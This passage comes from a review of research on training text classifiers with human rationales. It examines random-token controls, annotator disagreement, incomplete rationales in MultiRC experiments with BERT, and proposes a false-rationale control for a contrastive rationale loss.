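In English, accuracy was 3.7 points lower with random tokens than with the majority vote, which suggests that the choice of words mattered. In Portuguese, the two accuracies were the same. All the Portuguese accuracies fell between 0.897 and 0.909, a difference of about eight of the roughly 700 test comments. Every result comes from a single seed, and the soft rationales were used together with soft labels, so the results in either language don't settle whether the gains come from the human rationales.

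The random tokens in this study may not be a true control either. In English, the model trained on them had a token F1 of 0.635, almost as high as the model trained on the majority vote and far above the roughly 0.22 expected from random highlighting. Muscato and colleagues do not explain how they drew the tokens, but many were probably words that annotators had marked. The control used by Herrewijnen and colleagues avoids this overlap.

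People also disagree when they judge finished explanations. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's highlights on 40 HateXplain posts, from 1 to 5. For a sexist remark about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the five raters gave the same highlights plausibility scores of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a classifier can't match all of these readers at once.

### Incomplete and misleading rationales

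Even a rationale that annotators agree on may lack words that a model needs. Carton and colleagues cite a claim that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997. The annotator marked the release date in the source text but not the album's title, and this rationale scored 0.005 for sufficiency on their scale from 0 to 1. In another example, the annotator marked only one of the two insults in a comment. Removing the marked insult hardly changed the prediction because the other was still there, yet an attention loss would treat the unmarked one as a word to ignore.

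They also removed words from the rationales at random. For film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast, which indicates that the rationales repeat the same evidence. Reviewers usually state their verdict many times in a long review. This may be one reason wrong targets did so little damage, since the network had plenty of other evidence to learn from.

Some human rationales mislead a model. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested BERT on MultiRC, where a model reads a passage and decides whether an answer to a question is correct. BERT's accuracy was 68% with the full passage and 74% with only the human rationale. It got 26% of the texts wrong with only the rationale, but would have got 27% of those right with the full passage. Seeing only the rationale therefore corrected about 13% of all predictions and introduced errors in about 7%.

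Removing words from the rationale did more harm than adding irrelevant ones. With about 40% of the rationale removed, BERT did no better than it did on the full passage, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much smaller effect. Carton and colleagues used this result to train a model that first predicts the rationale and then the label. The standard version, which weights all errors equally, reached 67.0% on MultiRC, below the 68.1% of ordinary BERT. Their best version reached 71.2%. It gave marked tokens five times the weight of others, selected whole sentences and tagged the unselected text as unimportant instead of hiding it.

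The same approach gained 1.3 points on checking claims against Wikipedia and 0.4 points on e-SNLI, where the difference was not significant. Ignoring the rationales that misled BERT did not help on any dataset, perhaps because it left fewer examples to learn from. These gains are also hard to attribute to the human rationales, because each best version came from a search over 36 or 72 models and none of the comparisons used random words in place of the rationales. The tasks differ from sentiment analysis too, since the answer to a question often depends on a few particular words.

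### A random-word control for the contrastive loss

Flaws in the rationales affect any loss that uses them. If an annotator left out "breathtaking" in a positive review, the word can turn up in a random word set, and the contrastive rationale loss then lowers its score for the positive class. If the annotator of a negative review marked only "great" in "not great", the loss trains the classifier to treat "great" alone as evidence for the negative class.

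The random-token results apply less directly to Resck and colleagues' method. Herrewijnen and colleagues trained every layer of BERT, which has ample capacity to memorise a few hundred texts. In their main experiments, Resck and colleagues trained only a final layer and penalised large weights, so there was less memorisation to prevent. Their loss uses random words as negative examples, but they did not test it with random words as the positive example. That test would show whether their accuracy gains (0.09 to 0.56 points in the five cases where accuracy rose) depend on which words the annotators chose.

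For each text, the control would replace the rationale with a false one of the same length. The false rationale and the negatives should come from the same pool of words. If the false rationale contained only unmarked words while the negatives could include "great", training would push the score of "great" below that of "film" in positive reviews. The control would then be harmful instead of merely uninformative, because the contrastive loss acts on the scores that determine the label. An attention loss can direct attention to the wrong words without changing the decision.

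Drawing a new false rationale at every step turns the loss into a plain regulariser. Suppose three random sets have scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is 0.721, 1.221 or 1.521, depending on which set serves as the rationale, and the average is 1.154. The lowest possible average, 1.099, occurs when all three scores are equal. Training would therefore make the classifier respond less strongly to short fragments in general. Keeping one false rationale per text throughout would be closer to the control that Herrewijnen and colleagues used, since training could then push the classifier towards those particular choices. Running both versions would separate the two effects.

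The control with false rationales should measure explanations as well as accuracy. Training on any short fragments might improve sufficiency because the classifier gets used to them. If the AUPRC of LIME and SHAP also rose with false rationales, as the AUC of SHAP did for DeBERTa on HateXplain, then its rise with human rationales would not be evidence that the classifier had learned human reasons.
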